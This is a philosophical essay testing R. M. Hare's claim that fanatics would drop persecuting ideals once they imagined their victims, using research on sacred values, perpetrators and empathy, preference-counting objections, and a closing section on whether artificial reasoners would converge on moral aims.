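Psychologists call a value "sacred" if the people who hold it refuse to trade it for material benefits. In laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students responding to invented scenarios, people reacted angrily to such trades but were often willing to compromise. Some researchers concluded that these values were only "pseudosacred". If this were generally true, Hare could expect most professed fanatics to compromise once it became clear what they would have to sacrifice.

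In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this among people with a great deal at stake. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues in question. The researchers classed 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees as "moral absolutists" because they rejected any trade for peace, however much it would benefit their own people.

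The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic deal required Israel to give up 99% of the territory that settlers call Judea and Samaria. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third version included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

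When the deal included a material benefit, participants who were not absolutists objected less, but absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Absolutists reacted this way even when the benefit was a life free from war and terrorism, so the insult of being offered cash can't be the whole explanation.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students, and of reported joy at news of a suicide attack among refugees. Among settlers, intense support for violence fell to about a quarter of its previous level. Participants were not noticeably more confident that the deals would work, so they were apparently responding to the concessions themselves.

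Absolutism was common in these groups, but refusing to give up land, or a claim to return to a lost home, is different from wanting to persecute anyone. The researchers also offered benefits to the participants' own side and did not ask anyone to imagine life on the other side. A settler who would turn down any sum of money might still change his mind after fully imagining a refugee's position, and the experiment did not test this.

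The symbolic concessions offer Hare some encouragement, since they show that people who call a commitment absolute may still soften their opposition. But these people softened in response to a concession from their opponents, whereas Hare needs them to take their opponents' preferences seriously even when they get nothing in return.

### Fighters who put a cause above their families

*What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reviews two decades of research, much of it by Atran's own team, on people willing to die for a cause. Atran calls someone a "devoted actor" if they hold a value sacred and have "fused" their identity with a group. In one test of fusion, researchers show people a small circle labelled "Me" and a larger one for the group, in several degrees of overlap. People who place themselves entirely inside the group behave differently from everyone else.

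Between 2015 and 2018, researchers interviewed combatants in Iraq, including members of the jihadist group ISIS and the PKK, a Marxist-Leninist Kurdish organisation. Fighters from both were ready to abandon comrades who would compromise their beliefs and, if necessary, to sacrifice their families for the cause. When asked what they would do if their group gave up the value they were fighting for, the most devoted chose the value. The researchers checked these answers against casualties and time at the front, which makes them more convincing than survey answers alone.

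These fighters seem to hold their ideals more strongly than Hare expected. Someone who would die for an ideal presumably wants it more than he wants to live. If we can compare preferences between people at all, his preference for the ideal could outweigh the wish to live of a victim who values life as much as he does. The preferences of many victims would still outweigh those of a lone fanatic. But if a movement had more members this devoted than victims, Hare's method of adding up preferences might require the persecution.

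Hare could reply that many fighters would be less willing to die if they knew the facts. A man who expects to go to paradise isn't giving up as much as he seems to be. But belief in paradise can't explain the PKK fighters, who are secular and were as willing to make sacrifices as the members of ISIS. Some of their willingness probably comes from loyalty to comrades and fear of disgrace, in which case their willingness to make sacrifices overstates the strength of the ideal.

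Willingness to die is also poor evidence that a fighter has imagined his victims' suffering, since he can think often about his own death without ever thinking about them. His willingness to sacrifice his family is a bigger problem for Hare, because he knows them well and presumably has some idea of what they would suffer. But a fighter who agrees on a questionnaire to sacrifice his family may mean only that he would leave them unprotected, and he may not have thought hard about what that would be like for them.

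Some of the frontline questionnaires included willingness to kill civilians and to torture women and children in their measures of "costly sacrifice", along with willingness to carry out a suicide attack. But a combined score doesn't measure what a fighter understood about the people he said he would torture.

Atran also reports how common devoted actors were in four other populations:

| People surveyed | Sacred value | Share who were devoted actors |
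|---|---|---|
| Residents of two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment, 2014 | Strict Islamic law | About a third |
| Spaniards, 2014 | Democracy | 12%, and only after reminders of terrorist threats |
| Gazans after 15 months of war, 2025 | Islamic law as the law of the land | About a fifth |
| 613 Taiwanese reservists, first responders and others likely to face an invasion, 2025 | Democracy | 49% |

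The highest figure is for people devoted to democracy, so we can't use these shares to estimate the number of fanatics in Hare's sense. They do show that uncompromising devotion is fairly common in some places, especially where people feel threatened. If pure fanatics are rare, it must be because few devoted people have ideals that permit persecution, or because few who do would keep those ideals after honestly considering the victims.

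Brain imaging gives some support to the second explanation. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* describes an experiment in Spain with supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani associate of Al-Qaeda. In a scanner, participants rated how willing they were to fight and die for statements such as that nobody should ever caricature the Prophet Mohammed. According to a 2026 review, *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, two studies found that certain frontal areas were less active when participants rated their willingness to fight and die for sacred values than for other values. The reviewers think this is consistent with participants weighing costs and benefits less.

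If so, these participants were not doing what Hare calls critical thinking when they answered, though they might have given the same answers if they had been. The review also notes that the researchers chose participants for their extreme views, which limits how far we can generalise. It describes a study in which American liberals' brain activity suggested a defensive reaction when researchers challenged their political beliefs, so this kind of resistance isn't limited to fanatics.

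### Imagining people on the other side

Studies of empathy come closer to what Hare's argument requires. In a well-known experiment by C. Daniel Batson, Shannon Early and Giovanni Salvarani, published in 1997, students listened to an interview with a young woman in serious trouble. Some imagined how she felt, and others imagined how they would feel in her place. Both groups felt concern for her, but the second group also felt more distress of their own.

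This supports Hare's view that imagining suffering tends to produce an aversion to it. But it is a very easy case for his view, because the woman was a sympathetic stranger and the students had no ideal that required her to suffer. Students who felt distress could also have relieved it by thinking about something else, as a persecutor can.

People also find it easier to empathise with their own side. In 2017 Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe published three studies, of Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' attitudes to refugees and Greeks' attitudes to Germans. Participants who felt more empathy for the other group were more willing to help its members and less willing to see them harmed. Those who felt more empathy for their own group tended to be less willing to help the other group and more willing to see its members harmed, even after the researchers allowed for people's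 general level of empathy.

A fanatic may therefore imagine suffering vividly, but mainly that of his own people. This could make him more willing to persecute whoever he blames for it. Hare can reply that such a person still hasn't imagined his victims' suffering. But these studies found correlations, and hostility may cause people to withhold empathy, just as a lack of empathy may cause hostility. If hostility does have this effect, we can't assume that the fanatic's ideal depends on his failure to imagine what his victims suffer.

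### What perpetrators knew

The historian Christopher Browning describes in *Ordinary Men* (1992) how a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen shot some 1,500 Jews at Józefów, in Poland, in July 1942. Their commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen accepted. More dropped out once the shooting started. One of them, a tailor, began talking to a mother and daughter he was about to kill, learned that they were Germans from Kassel, and decided to stop taking part.

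The tailor's story is what Hare would predict, although it may have mattered to the tailor that the women were German. Later operations also fit Hare's prediction, because the policemen found it easier to put people on trains to death camps, where others did the killing out of their sight. But most of those who shot people at close range at Józefów carried on. Browning attributes this more to conformity and obedience than to ideology, so their behaviour is better evidence about the followers whom Hare thought fanatics could mislead than about fanatics themselves. Browning's evidence comes largely from testimony that the men gave to prosecutors in the 1960s, when they had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance.

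Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and a committed Nazi, complained to SS generals at Posen in October 1943 that every German seemed to know one decent Jew who ought to be spared. Evidently even people who accepted the policy often hesitated over someone they knew, which again fits Hare's prediction. But Himmler went on to say that most of his audience knew what it was to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and he praised them for enduring this and remaining decent.

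These men had seen what they were doing and continued. Himmler encouraged them to treat their horror as a hardship they had nobly overcome. Hannah Arendt remarked in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) that the trick was to turn the killers' pity back upon themselves, so that they thought about the terrible things they had to watch and not about the people they were killing. If she was right, the generals had not imagined their victims' position in the way Hare requires, even though they had seen the bodies.

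Hare can explain the generals in this way, but if he takes every persecutor's persistence as proof that the persecutor hasn't really imagined the victims, his claim becomes untestable. We need independent evidence of what a person has understood, such as whether he can describe what his victims want and fear in terms they would accept. A torturer who knows exactly which threats will break a prisoner understands a good deal about him. His understanding may fall short of full representation, but it is hard to call it a simple failure to imagine.

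### Ideals that hold a person together

If Katsafanas is right that fanatics need their sacred values to preserve their psychological unity, they have a reason to avoid thinking about their victims. Most of us can admit that we might have chosen another career or spouse and still care just as much about the one we have. A fanatic can't admit the same about his ideal, because if he came to doubt it he would no longer know who he was.

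In *How Nietzsche's insights can help fight fanaticism*, written for a general audience, Katsafanas compares the fanatic's need for certainty to that of a husband who needs to believe his wife is faithful despite all the evidence. He thinks fanatics often find this certainty in "resentment narratives", which blame all their troubles on another group. Such a story excuses their failures and gives them an enemy and an identity. They then have little reason to want the conflict to end, because they would lose that identity too.

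On this account, information alone may not change a fanatic's mind, and it may make him more defensive. Better reasoning won't necessarily help either. Katsafanas points out that fanatics are often irrational about only one thing and reason competently about everything that follows from it. For example, ISIS published a question-and-answer pamphlet about which captives its members could enslave and rape. The pamphlet drew careful distinctions and argued consistently from its premises. Better reasoning from the same premises might only have made it more thorough.

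Katsafanas's view helps Hare in one way. If a fanatic keeps his ideal because he is afraid of falling apart without it, he hasn't examined it with open eyes and is not a pure fanatic. Hare can therefore accept that most fanatics are very hard to persuade and still say that consistent ones are rare. But he can no longer expect the rest to give up their ideals when they learn the facts. Brandt's treatment might fail with them for much the same reason it fails with the alcoholic.

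It is less clear how many fanatics Katsafanas's account fits. He supports it with Nietzsche's psychology and a few striking cases, and he admits that it is hard to tell whether a particular person holds a belief because of evidence or because he needs it. Atran reports one finding that gives the account some support. When people felt socially excluded, values that had been important to them became sacred, and they became more willing to make sacrifices for those values. This suggests that insecurity can strengthen a commitment, but it doesn't show that all strong commitments come from insecurity.

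### People who leave

If fanatics' ideals depend on ignorance, we should expect some of them to change their minds when they leave the group that kept them ignorant. Atran describes a study in 35 Spanish prisons that compared convicted jihadists with members of violent Latino gangs and with other criminals. The prisoners had served an average of nearly five years since sentencing. In that time, gang members became less attached to their gangs and to honour, the value they had cared about most. The jihadists remained as attached as before to their group and their religion, although the authorities had separated them from their comrades.

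The study suggests that time and distance are not enough to make people give up an ideal, though attachment to Islam is not the same as wanting to persecute anyone, and the study doesn't seem to have given the jihadists new information about their victims. Direct experience of what an ideal leads to is sometimes not enough either. Atran's team interviewed Sunni Arabs in Iraqi camps for displaced people soon after the defeat of ISIS in Mosul. Most had at first welcomed ISIS as a revolution, then came to see its rule as brutal, corrupt and hypocritical. They rejected ISIS but still wanted a caliphate under Islamic law, the ideal in whose name it had ruled them.

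People who give up one fanatical ideal may replace it with another. Katsafanas describes Devon Arthurs, a young American neo-Nazi who converted to Islam and in 2017 confessed to killing his two neo-Nazi roommates. Arthurs reasoned that he should retaliate because neo-Nazis encourage violence against Muslims. Katsafanas concludes that a fanatic can care less about what his ideal is than about having one he can treat as absolute. If we counted only neo-Nazis, Arthurs would count as support for Hare's prediction.

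Derek Black's case supports Hare's claim better. Black, whose father founded the white supremacist website Stormfront, grew up in the white nationalist movement and publicly renounced its beliefs in 2013. Eli Saslow's *Rising Out of Hatred* (2018) describes how this happened. An Orthodox Jewish student at Black's college in Florida began inviting Black to Sabbath dinners. Another student spent many months arguing with Black about the evidence for racial differences and the harm the movement did. Black came to accept that the movement's factual claims were false and that people had suffered because of them.

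Facts, reasoning and a better understanding of the victims all seem to have contributed, as Hare would expect. But Black also cared what new friends thought, and Brandt's test excludes that kind of influence. We can't tell from Black's story whether the same facts would have been enough coming from a stranger.

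## Whether the argument makes morality depend on psychology

Even if all persecutors changed their minds once they came to know their victims, as Derek Black did, some philosophers would still reject Hare's argument. They think persecution would be wrong even if nobody ever changed their mind about it, and they complain that Hare makes morality depend on psychology. This complaint usually conflates two objections, one about counting preferences and one about imagining them.

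The objection about counting is that if right and wrong depend on how many people want something and how strongly, then a persecution can be made right by enough people wanting it. The objection about imagining is that Hare relies on a link between representing a victim's suffering and coming to share her preferences, and he can't explain what kind of link it is without undermining his argument. Answering one objection doesn't answer the other. The total of everyone's preferences might favour persecution even if imagining the victims' suffering always led people to share their preferences. And a fanatic who hadn't acquired his victims' preferences would have no reason of his own to care about the total, even if it never favoured persecution.

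### A thousand and one zealots

Ten people belong to a minority that 1,001 zealots want to wipe out. Each of the ten has a preference of −100 against being killed, and each zealot has a preference of +1 for killing them. The victims' preferences add up to −1,000 and the zealots' to +1,001, so killing the ten satisfies preferences better on balance than sparing them. According to preference utilitarianism, the zealots ought to do it. If two of the zealots had had no opinion, the theory would have counted the killing as wrong, although the victims would have lost just as much.

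The zealots needn't be fanatics who would go to the gas chamber for their ideal. Each wants the persecution only a hundredth as much as each victim wants to live, but their combined preferences outweigh the victims' because there are more than a hundred zealots for every victim. Real minorities have been that small. In 1933, Jews made up less than one per cent of Germany's population.

A preference of strength +1 is stronger than it looks, though. In an essay reprinted in Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), John Harsanyi measured the strength of a preference by the risks a person would take to satisfy it. Suppose the zealots value their own lives as much as the victims value theirs. On Harsanyi's measure, each zealot would then accept up to a one in a hundred chance of dying to bring the persecution about. If all 1,001 took that risk, about ten of them would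 die. The example therefore requires zealots who would together give up as many lives as they want to take. If each would accept only a one in a million chance of death, which seems closer to ordinary prejudice, it would take more than ten million zealots to outweigh ten victims, and more than 500 billion to outweigh half a million. So Hare's theory gives large minorities a good deal of protection against mild hatred, but gives much less to a handful of people whom a whole nation would like to see killed.

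Hare can also dispute whose preferences belong in the sum. Carvalho de Oliveira suggests that only pure fanatics count in favour of the persecution, since the others would give up their ideal if someone corrected their mistakes, though he finds Hare unclear about this. His suggestion does seem to follow from the test Hare borrowed from Brandt, which excludes preferences that wouldn't survive exposure to logic and the facts. If two of the zealots wanted the ten dead only because they believed a false rumour, excluding their preferences would reverse the result. Carvalho de Oliveira adds that nothing in Hare's theory limits the sum to the people directly involved, so horrified strangers count too. Strangers who sympathise with the zealots would also count. These corrections may change the total, but Hare's verdict on the persecution would still depend on it.

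### The dilemma for the pure fanatic

Hare doesn't deny that his argument makes morality depend on psychology. His dilemma for the pure fanatic relies on it, because either other preferences outweigh the fanatic's ideal and he has to stop prescribing it, or the ideal is strong enough that utilitarianism endorses it. If the preferences of 1,000 zealots would exactly balance those of their victims, the fanatic has to give up his ideal when there are 999 zealots, and Hare has to endorse it when there are 1,001.

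Hare had accepted this second possibility in a 1976 essay, which Sen and Williams also reprinted. He wrote that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering it caused them, "it ought to be satisfied".

The dilemma is a good defence of Hare's consistency, because a fanatic who accepts the premises and the facts must also accept the conclusion. But the objection about counting is that Hare's theory sometimes implies that the fanatic is right, not that the fanatic can defy the theory. The dilemma confirms that the theory sometimes has this implication.

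Hare's assurance that this will never happen in practice is also more convincing for a lone fanatic than for a crowd. He thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had strong enough desires, and this is plausible, since one man's ideal would have had to outweigh millions of lives. But none of the 1,001 zealots has an ideal strong enough to outweigh even one life, so Hare can't rely on immensely strong ideals being rare. He has to claim that large, determined crowds with very few victims are rare, which is harder to believe given the history of lynch mobs.

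Hare's son, the philosopher John Hare, objects to letting the stronger of two desires decide what justice requires, because this ignores how central each desire is to a person's life (Moral Apologetics, *Summary of Chapter 5 of John Hare's The Moral Gap*). A woman may feel no great passion for her religion from day to day, although it shapes nearly everything she does. Her neighbours' desire to drive her out may be stronger but gone within a week. Brandt raised a related problem by asking whether a sadistic wish that lasts for an hour of anger should count for less than one that lasts a month. Hare could try to build centrality or duration into his measure of strength, but he would need to justify this from the logic of "ought", and it is hard to see how he could.

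### Fantastic cases

Hare's main reply to examples like the zealots is that they are far-fetched, and that our horror at his verdict on them proves nothing. In the 1976 essay he imagines his fully informed archangel bringing up ordinary children. Since the children couldn't be trusted to add up preferences, the archangel would teach them general principles so thoroughly that they couldn't break one without "the greatest repugnance". He would choose the principles by weighting each possible case by how likely the children were to face it. Cases in which persecution satisfied more preferences than it frustrated would get hardly any weight, so the children would learn never to persecute anyone.

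On this view, when we recoil from killing the ten, we react as a wise utilitarian would have raised us to react. If we were told that the zealots now numbered 1,001, we ought still to refuse, because people who want to persecute someone can't be trusted to do the calculation. Hare says much the same about sadists. Their victims nearly always suffer more than the sadists enjoy themselves, sadists can often find substitutes or even a cure, and letting them have their way would have enormous side effects.

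This is a strong argument for teaching people an absolute ban on persecution. It is less successful as an explanation of why persecution is wrong, because the archangel doesn't rely on the ban himself. Hare says that critical thinking can use any hypothetical cases, "even fantastic ones", and he uses some of his own, such as the bacillus that changes people's skin colour. The archangel would conclude that the 1,001 zealots ought to go ahead. Hare's critics want to know whether the archangel would be right, and showing that such cases are rare doesn't answer their question.

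Munzer questions whether the awkward cases are all so fantastic. He asks about Roman crowds who preferred gladiatorial combat to any other entertainment, and gladiators who had no strong objection to it. Hare thought the Romans should have held chariot races or football matches instead, since modern crowds find such sports just as exciting. Munzer replies that Romans who had grown up with gladiators might have found football as dull as most of us find lawn bowls. Changing their tastes would also have taken time and money they preferred to spend on other things. A utilitarian has to start from the preferences people already have. Munzer doesn't claim to show that the games satisfied more preferences than they frustrated, which would take a solid knowledge of Roman social history, but he asks why Hare's critics should have to prove it.

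Hare could answer that his critics make morality depend on psychology more directly than he does. Utilitarianism.net's profile *Richard M Hare* explains that he rejected reliance on moral intuitions even when philosophers work them into a consistent system. He thought such a system would describe how people in a particular culture think, without telling anyone what they ought to do. This is a serious point, since a Nazi could systematise his intuitions too. But Hare relies on intuitions about the words "ought" and "I", and Munzer doubts that these are much more secure. Munzer thinks we can remove moral intuitions that rest on bias or false information. He expects that nearly everyone would then be more confident that a taste for watching men die deserves little weight than that they have added up all the preferences correctly.

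Bernard Williams made a different criticism in *Hare and Critics* (1988), a collection of essays on *Moral Thinking* edited by Douglas Seanor and Nick Fotion. Someone brought up as Hare recommends finds persecution unthinkable. If she also accepts Hare's theory, she has to regard her revulsion as a device that usually produces good results. Williams argued that nobody can see a situation in both ways at once. Hare compared her to a commander who keeps both tactics and the aim of victory in mind in battle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this comparison works for rules of thumb, which a commander follows only as long as they help him win, but Hare wanted moral principles to go deeper than rules of thumb.

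### Leaving some preferences out

Harsanyi was a preference utilitarian, but he thought the zealots' preferences should not go into the sum. He counted only people's true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in the right frame of mind. These can differ from the preferences they show in their behaviour. But a well-informed sadist may truly want to hurt people, so Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and resentment. He based our duties to other people on general goodwill, and he argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. If the zealots are malicious, excluding their antisocial preferences reduces their +1,001 to zero.

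In *Problems with act-utilitarianism and with malevolent preferences* (1988), his contribution to *Hare and Critics*, Harsanyi extended the exclusion to external preferences, which are preferences about matters outside one's own life and experience, such as how strangers should live. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already argued against counting them. Sen and Williams give the example of a man who doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that a certain woman not read it. His stronger wish seems to have less claim on us, because what she reads is her own business.

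Excluding malevolent preferences and excluding external ones have different effects. A sadist who wants the experience of hurting someone has a malevolent preference that isn't external. A Nazi bureaucrat may feel no malice towards anybody and still think that the world would be better without Jews, so only the ban on external preferences would exclude his ideal. But that ban also excludes a mother's wish that her children flourish after her death, and our wish that people we love keep their virtue when life makes this difficult. John Hare uses the second example, according to Moral Apologetics' summary of his *God's Command*.

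R. M. Hare's premises don't seem to allow either exclusion. Conditional reflection gives me whatever preferences the other person has, and universalizability then requires me to count equal preferences equally, "whatever their content" (*Moral Thinking*, quoted by Munzer). At the critical level, Hare has to give the Marquis de Sade's wish to torture people the same weight as Mother Teresa's wish to help the poor, if the two wishes are equally strong. He could exclude de Sade's wish as malicious only if he had already judged that malice is bad, and he bars such judgements from critical thinking. Harsanyi can appeal to goodwill because he starts from it, whereas Hare claimed to start from logic and the facts.

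External preferences were a harder problem for Hare. He set them aside in *Moral Thinking* to simplify the argument, though he said he still believed a full account would give weight to all preferences. Gibbard argued in *Hare and Critics* that if Hare included them, two fully rational people might disagree about what ought to be done. Gibbard doubted that conditional reflection applies to every external preference. If it doesn't, someone could fully understand a zealot's ideal without coming to share it, and people who began with different ideals could end with different moral judgements.

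Hare could have avoided this by excluding external preferences as irrational, but Rønnow-Rasmussen reports several reasons he was reluctant. His basic theory seemed to require him to include all preferences. Without external preferences, he would have a weaker explanation of why we should keep promises to the dying. He also thought that people could be fanatical about personal preferences, so excluding external ones wouldn't get rid of fanatics. And he would lose his argument against people with ideals, which is that an ideal is one preference among others and the others outweigh it. If Hare refused to weigh the ideal, the fanatic could fairly complain that Hare had ruled against it in advance.

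Some philosophers have looked for a way to exclude external preferences without making a moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a "sympathetic" sense of "I", in which supposing that I am the zealot commits me only to caring about his experiences. This would exclude his ideal, but Hare would have to choose between several senses of "I", which is embarrassing because he wanted the logic of the word to settle the matter.

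Mane Hajdin argued in 1990 that careful imagining already excludes preferences whose satisfaction makes no difference to a person's experience. Suppose a man wants other people not to engage in homosexual acts, even if he never finds out whether they do. When I imagine being him, everything feels the same whether he gets his wish or not, so Hajdin concluded that I acquire no preference on his behalf. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that conditional reflection covers what the man wants as well as what he feels. Hare would have to agree, since he held that cheating people harms them even if they never know about it. He also needs to count what victims want, as well as what they feel, if his argument is to cover painless killing.

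Munzer wants to discount some preferences because of their content, but he gives a good example of the danger. In 1984 he observed that many people had moral intuitions in favour of discounting the sexual preferences of homosexuals. Hare ignores the content of preferences, which protects a minority from that kind of judgement but also makes him count the wishes of people who want the minority punished.

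### Whether the link with imagination is a fact or a definition

Whichever preferences Hare counts, the fanatic has to acquire them by imagining his victims' positions. Gibbard thought it was an empirical question whether people can fully represent some preferences without coming to share them. Hare thought it was a conceptual question, but either answer creates a difficulty for him.

If the principle of conditional reflection is an empirical generalisation, one counterexample would refute it. A camp official who fully grasped what his prisoners were going through but acquired no preference against it would be such a counterexample. Such people might exist because, as Brandt remarked in *Hare and Critics*, someone may take no interest in another person's desires if he thinks them irrational. Hare could claim only that nearly everyone acquires the preference, but then the exceptional official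 would have made no mistake.

If the principle is conceptual, no official can be a counterexample. On this reading, fully representing the prisoners' situation includes sharing their preferences, so a man who acquires none of those preferences has not fully represented it, however much he knows. But we can then no longer learn anything from the principle about actual fanatics. Similarly, if I refuse to call anyone a true friend once he has betrayed me, I can be certain that no true friend has betrayed me, but that won't help me guess which of my friends will.

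Hare's claim that fanatics fail to imagine their victims' suffering is interesting if we take the words in their ordinary sense. A man then fails to imagine his victims if he has never thought about them or has a false picture of their lives, and we can often discover this by talking to him. But the claim is certain only in a strict sense, in which he fails unless he comes to want what they want. A torturer who understands his prisoner well doesn't fail in the ordinary sense. We can't tell from his conduct whether he fails in the strict sense, since Hare allows that a strong enough ideal could outweigh whatever preferences he has acquired.

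Hare would also need to show that the link is conceptual. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects Hare's attempt to explain the link by the meaning of "I" and concludes that Hare is left merely asserting it.

Rabinowicz proposes that conditional reflection is instead a requirement of rationality. If so, the official can break it without refuting it, just as people can contradict themselves without refuting the rule against contradiction. But Hare can't use such a requirement to predict what fanatics will do after imagining their victims' suffering.

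### Facts that any moral theory needs

Hare's general defence is that sound moral reasoning always needs facts, which must include facts about what people want. Whether a surgeon may cut someone open depends largely on whether the patient wants the operation, yet nobody concludes that medical ethics is a branch of psychology. On Hare's view, the principle that we should give equal weight to equal preferences doesn't change when people's wants change. We need psychology to apply it, as a doctor needs to know about allergies to apply the principle that she should not harm her patients.

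This answers only the crudest form of the objection about counting. Almost all critics accept that the victims' wish to live is relevant, but they object that Hare also treats the zealots' wish to kill them as a reason for killing them. Sen and Williams distinguish the view that a thing matters only if somebody wants it from the view that it matters in proportion to how much people want it. We might accept the first view without the second, and then say that the victims' wish to live matters more than the zealots' ideal, whatever the total strength of each. Sen and Williams admit that, oddly, something could then be highly valuable as long as one person faintly wanted it and worthless as soon as nobody did.

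They also suggest that some things are valuable even if nobody wants them. People under a severely oppressive regime may not have the courage to want freedom, or enough experience of it to know what they are missing. Suppose the zealots want to enslave the ten, and years of ill-treatment have left each victim with a preference of only −5 against it. Fifty-one zealots would now be enough to outweigh them, so persecutors would weaken the case against persecution by breaking their victims' spirits. Hare can reply that he counts the preferences the victims would have if they were fully informed, and most of them would probably want to be free. But he also held that people who have taken full account of facts and logic still have "sheer autonomous preferences", which we can only accept, so he can't guarantee that a strong preference for freedom will be among them.

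Munzer asks why preferences should determine what is morally relevant. He points out that Hare first calls effects on preferences "candidates" for the morally relevant features of an action, but soon treats them as if this were established. A religious believer might propose instead that what matters is whether God can accept the action, which is different from whether anybody prefers to do what God accepts. Munzer doesn't see how the logic of "ought" could rule this out. Hare would answer that to prescribe something is to express a preference for it, so any prescriptive judgement involves a preference. That explains why my moral judgement has to express what I want, but it doesn't show that I must want people to get what they want when I judge morally.

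### Wrongs that no majority could make right

For a follower of Kant, the number of zealots doesn't affect whether they may kill the ten. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means, and the zealots treat their victims as obstacles to the society they want. Hare believed that he was close to Kant, and in 1993 he published an essay asking whether Kant could have been a utilitarian. Kant writes in the *Groundwork* that respecting other people as ends involves making their ends our own, as far as possible. Hare thought that if I adopt everyone's ends and they conflict, I have to weigh them as he recommends. But in the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant adds that the ends must not be immoral. This condition would exclude the zealots' ideal before the weighing starts. Harsanyi wanted to exclude such ideals, but Hare's premises rule this out.

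Kantians achieve this, but they rely on a premise that a fanatic may reject. He can deny that his victims have the standing that Kant gives to every rational being, or say that his ideal matters more. Kant's own test is whether we can will our principle as a universal law, and a Nazi who is willing to die by his principle doesn't obviously fail it.

T. M. Scanlon, another contributor to *Hare and Critics*, set out a related view, contractualism, in an essay for Sen and Williams's collection. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. Each of the ten victims can reasonably reject a rule that lets the zealots kill her. A zealot's only complaint against a rule forbidding this is that it frustrates his ideal. Contractualists usually compare such complaints one person at a time, so a thousand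 zealots have no stronger case against her than one does. Comparing them this way gives the answer most people want here, but makes it harder to explain why a rescuer who can reach either one drowning swimmer or five should save the five.

Moral realists, who believe that moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants, can give the most direct answer. On their view, if killing the ten was wrong when there were 999 zealots, it is still wrong when there are 1,001, and the zealots are mistaken. But realists have to explain how we know such facts, and a fanatic may also be a realist, convinced that the facts support his ideal. Other realists can say that his ideal is false without having any argument that would persuade him.

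Hare doubted that realists and their opponents really disagree. In "Moral Objectivity", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagined two philosophers discussing a dispute about pacifism. One says the parties have different opinions about whether fighting is right, and the other says they have different feelings about it. Hare thought both philosophers were describing the same situation and "disagreeing merely about words". In "Nothing Matters" (1959), he asked what difference it would make if all objective values vanished from the world while people went on caring about the same things.

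In most disputes about persecution, whether we side with Hare or the realist might make no difference to the verdict, because they would both condemn the persecutor and disagree only about what they were doing when they condemned him. But in the case of the zealots, when the thousand-and-first zealot arrives, the realist still says that the killing is wrong, while Hare, if he reasons as his archangel would, has to say that it is right.

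## Whether a better-informed artificial reasoner would give up a fanatical ideal

No human persecutor knows as much as Hare's archangel, so Hare could always say that those who kept their ideals had failed to imagine their victims' suffering properly. An artificial reasoner might come closer to the archangel's knowledge, because it could take in every published survivor testimony. It also needn't fear disgrace or the loss of its identity. If it still held a fanatical ideal, a failure to imagine the victims' suffering would be a much less convincing explanation.

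Whether it would give up the ideal depends on three questions:

- Can it represent suffering in Hare's sense, or can it only predict what sufferers say and do?
- If it can represent suffering, does that change what it aims at?
- Does it make moral judgements at all, or is it an amoralist, whom Hare's argument can't reach?

Philosophers have argued about all three, and researchers have run relevant experiments with language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. There is little direct evidence, since none of these experiments gave a model a persecuting ideal and then got it to imagine the victims.

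### The hope that knowledge improves aims

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers contrasted two views of what very intelligent machines would value. On the view he associates with Hume, a system could value anything, however intelligent and rational it was. On the view he associates with Kant, some values are more rational than others, and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence goes along with rationality, machines would become more moral as they became more intelligent. Chalmers leaned towards Hume. He also saw a drawback in Kant's view, since later machines might reject the values their designers had chosen. That rejection would be welcome if the designers' values were fanatical.

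In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung examines several arguments for convergence, the view that better reasoning and knowledge bring better aims. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a machine better than us at all other reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning, and able to recognize when a goal isn't worth pursuing. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features depend on each other, so a machine could hardly excel at one without the other. Dung also mentions Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany, but counts Werner Heisenberg as an exception. This is weak evidence that better reasoning brings better aims, because many of the scientists who didn't support the regime were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues, and hardly needed superior moral insight to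 reject Nazism.

Other arguments depend on moral realism. *Against Coercion* (2026) says that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and machines will come to share moral values. It is only a chance because we don't know how anyone discovers such truths. Olle Häggström adds the premise that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. A superintelligence that knew the moral truths would then be motivated to act on them. Hare accepts something close to Häggström's premise, since he thinks moral judgements are prescriptive, but he denies that there are moral truths, so his argument has to rely on the victims' preferences instead.

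*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that language models give ethical answers by default because they learn from human writing, where facts and values are mixed together, and so pick up both. The argument applies only to language models, but it may explain why current ones seldom sound like fanatics. However, people have also written a great deal in defence of persecution, and a model that learned mainly from that writing would presumably pick up the values in it the same way.

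### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended the opposing view. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner.

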